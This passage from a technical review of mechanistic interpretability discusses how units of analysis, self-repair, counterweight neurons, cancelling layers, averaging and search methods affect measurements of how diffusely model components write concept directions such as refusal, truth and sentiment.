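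One can't rank the rows by their shares, because some are shares of a direction and others are shares of a behaviour. The same set of components can have a much larger share of a behaviour than of the direction, as with refusal. Other components may therefore do a good deal of the writing for lying and emotion, despite the high percentages.

The traces that lead back to particular words are those for film reviews, insults and the instruction to lie. In all three cases, single words carry much of the signal, so there is less computation to trace.

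### How the unit changes the count

If the ninety neurons in the example belong to two MLP layers, 45 in each, then each layer contributes 22.5 and the head contributes 10. Counting by layer lowers the half-count from 36 to 2 and the participation ratio from 25 to 2.7, and the head, which ranked first, now ranks last. The contributions are also more even by this count, because 2.7 is close to the maximum of 3, while 25 is far below the maximum of 91. A participation ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the unit and the number of units.

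Analysing a model by whole layers can make a diffuse computation look localised. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that decide between a small reward soon and a large one later. Patching picked out a few layers, above all attention in layer 24, and they conclude that the preference is localisable. However, their methods agree on a region from layer 17 to layer 35, which is more than half of the model.

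According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a model uses mostly the same heads and MLP layers on different inputs for one task, but mostly different neurons, so averaging over inputs tends to spread the credit across many neurons.

Attention heads may not be the natural unit of computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into learned subcomponents and finds none confined to a single head. Most have some weight in every head of their layer. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that heads compute things jointly. If they do, a ranking of individual heads would show one mechanism as several heads with middling scores.

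### Redundancy and self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing a component usually lowers the answer's logit by less than the component directly contributed to it. One would expect a drop at least as large as that contribution, since removal can also disturb later layers. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

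When an important attention layer was removed, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely next token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Google DeepMind trained this model without it.

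Self-repair of this size makes components that write strongly look weak when they are removed. If later components restored 70% of what the head in the example writes, removing it would lower the total by 3 instead of 10, or about 5%. Rushing and Nanda think that rankings often stay the same, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large error leaves them on top. The rankings of borderline components are less reliable. A few neurons often did much of the repair on a given token, but they varied from token to token. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

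Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is often not a reaction at all. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron out of about 459,000 accounted for 53% of the model's effect on the verdict. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, two neurons accounted for 54% to 57%. They then changed the signal in these core neurons by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons or parts of heads) contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

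$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the core carries no signal and −1 when it carries the signal of the opposite statement. In 52 of the 68 cases the slope $\gamma_r$ was negative, which means that "counterweights" oppose the core in proportion to its signal. Removing the core therefore also removes their opposition, without a separate mechanism that responds to the damage.

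Different ablations give different answers because they correspond to different values of $\lambda$. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so its neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda=-2$, which pushes the verdict towards "false" twice as hard as swapping in its activation from the false statement would. On the false statement, zero corresponds to $\lambda=+2$ and strengthens the correct answer. Studies that zero whole heads, such as the one on lying in Llama 3.1, may therefore be inserting a signal as well as removing one.

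Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one token, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of activations. They also chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights promote or suppress words about truth, so other components may behave differently. Still, the distinction between counterweights and backups matters for measuring diffuseness, because direct attribution includes a counterweight as a negative write but misses a true backup, which writes nothing until something else fails.

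### Opposing writes

Counterweights are one example of components that write against each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a more general pattern in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Over about 100,000 tokens, the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed the same way. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

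The pattern develops during pretraining and involves both attention and MLP layers. It is strongest on numbers, dates and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggers about 12 such reversals across the model's layers, compared with fewer than 8 for the word "sustainability". This complicates tracing, because researchers usually measure truth and refusal directions at full stops and chat-format tokens.

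If one layer writes 6 along a concept direction and the next writes −5, they are two of the largest contributions in the model when listed separately, but as one block they add up to 1 and may drop out of the ranking. The comparison by Patrawala and colleagues covers whole output vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the cancellation falls along any particular concept direction. GPT-2 lacks this pattern of cancellation, which may be one reason its sentiment circuit was comparatively easy to trace.

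### Averaging over prompts and layers

A direction can also look diffuse because it combines several mechanisms. In the earlier example, ten topic features each trigger refusal on a different tenth of harmful requests. Averaging over requests first gives a participation ratio of 10, while any single request gives 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, averaging attribution scores over examples can merge separate mechanisms into one apparent circuit. It instead groups the examples first and looks for a circuit in each group. These circuits separated variants of a task better than circuits from random groups did.

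Layers raise a similar problem. *The Concept Allocation Zone*, which Henry published in May 2026 and revised in August, tracks how well a model separates text with and without a concept at each layer $l$:

$$S(l)=\frac{\lVert\bar x_P^{(l)}-\bar x_N^{(l)}\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P^{(l)}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_N^{(l)}\right)}}$$

The ratio at each layer is the distance between the two average activations divided by a measure of the spread within each group. A zone is the run of layers around one peak of this curve, bounded by the low points on either side. Across 35 models and seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, a concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model, compared with 3.4 in the May version. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the curve for the order of events in time peaks at layers 4 and 12.

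Henry compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks in 34 cases. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. If a head writes 10 along the shallow direction and nothing else in its output lies along the deep one, its contribution in a trace from the deep direction is only 1.2 to 4.1. Important early writers can therefore appear among the many small contributions. Sentiment had no cases with two such peaks, which fits its relatively simple trace.

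The evidence that these zones matter to the model's behaviour is weaker. The zones cover every layer by definition, so the finding that a concept occupies a span of layers partly follows from how they are defined. The main causal test removes the same direction that defines the separation, which guarantees some loss of separation. A test on next-token predictions found no advantage for removing the direction at the peaks. None of Henry's seven advance predictions were confirmed in the August version. In one informative failure, removing a direction worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, whereas the choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. Henry calls the first group's encoding redundant, although these are also the older models.

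### Different circuits for the same task

Many of the sets in the table come from searches that add or drop components until they reach a threshold, and the earlier search for refusal layers gave different sets depending on how ties were broken. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show how much such sets can vary. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections between components that can do a task when every other connection is set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier set. They mainly used the task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" over "John".

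Two of these sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections (each under 4% of the total), both got every example right. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those in either set. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. For the first task, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

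Established search methods were also unstable. One of them, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Its result depended on the order in which it visited the heads of a layer, and even more on the type of ablation. With the same threshold, its circuits averaged 353 connections when it replaced removed connections with values from another prompt and 2,195 when it set them to zero, so the same task in the same model would look about six times as diffuse with zero ablation.

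The criterion for success also affects how many solutions there are. Many sets pass the main test, which only requires giving the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used another method and required the circuit to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% under the looser criterion. They suggest that the stricter criterion only adds connections unrelated to the task. Alternatively, the looser one may accept circuits the model doesn't normally rely on, since switching off 96% of a network and searching for a remainder that still gives the right answer is quite different from observing the network in normal operation.

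### A small core or a product of the method

Diffuse writing may still have a small core. Chen and colleagues argue against this, but part of their evidence supports it. Over 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the sets averaged 929 connections, and 11 connections appeared in all 20, where chance would produce essentially none. Those 11 alone got over 90% of examples right, and three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, got 86.7%.

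Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is necessary, as one would expect if other parts of the model can compensate for one missing connection but not for two. When they split the task by the order of the names, they also found working circuits without the three connections. But within each half of the data, the right answer is always the name in the same position, so a circuit can succeed by copying, say, the first name, which wouldn't solve the original task.

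A core that recurs in every search could still be a reliable shortcut and only a small part of how the full model does the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of names it attends to. With nearly everything else switched off, such a head could favour the right answer by lowering the logit of the repeated name more than that of the correct name.

On the other reading, which components appear to matter depends largely on the method used to find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the circuits that two attribution methods found for the same task. The two circuits shared only 23% of the components found in either, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so in this comparison the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task. The emotion study also supports this reading, since removing random heads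 from Qwen did more than half as much damage as removing the top-ranked ones.

Differences in method don't explain all of the variation between cases. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to two similar tasks, in which a model keeps track of a state while applying operations from one of two mathematical groups. In both, the state depended on only one or two directions out of 3,584. For one group, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of editing the state. For the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting a route of four connections removed 69%. Some computations seem to run through one place and others through several, and the small number of directions did not distinguish the two.

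The evidence for a small core is strongest where components turn an existing signal into an answer or pass it on. The verdict neurons write words such as "true" and "yes", and the speech model receives emotion as an existing signal. For directions in the middle of a chat model, where the concept itself is computed, the few direct measurements show a handful of strong writers and a long tail of weaker ones that supplies about half of the total. Writing there is partly concentrated and partly diffuse. Lowering a search's threshold adds components from the tail to the strong writers, so the size of the set it finds depends on the threshold as much as on the model.
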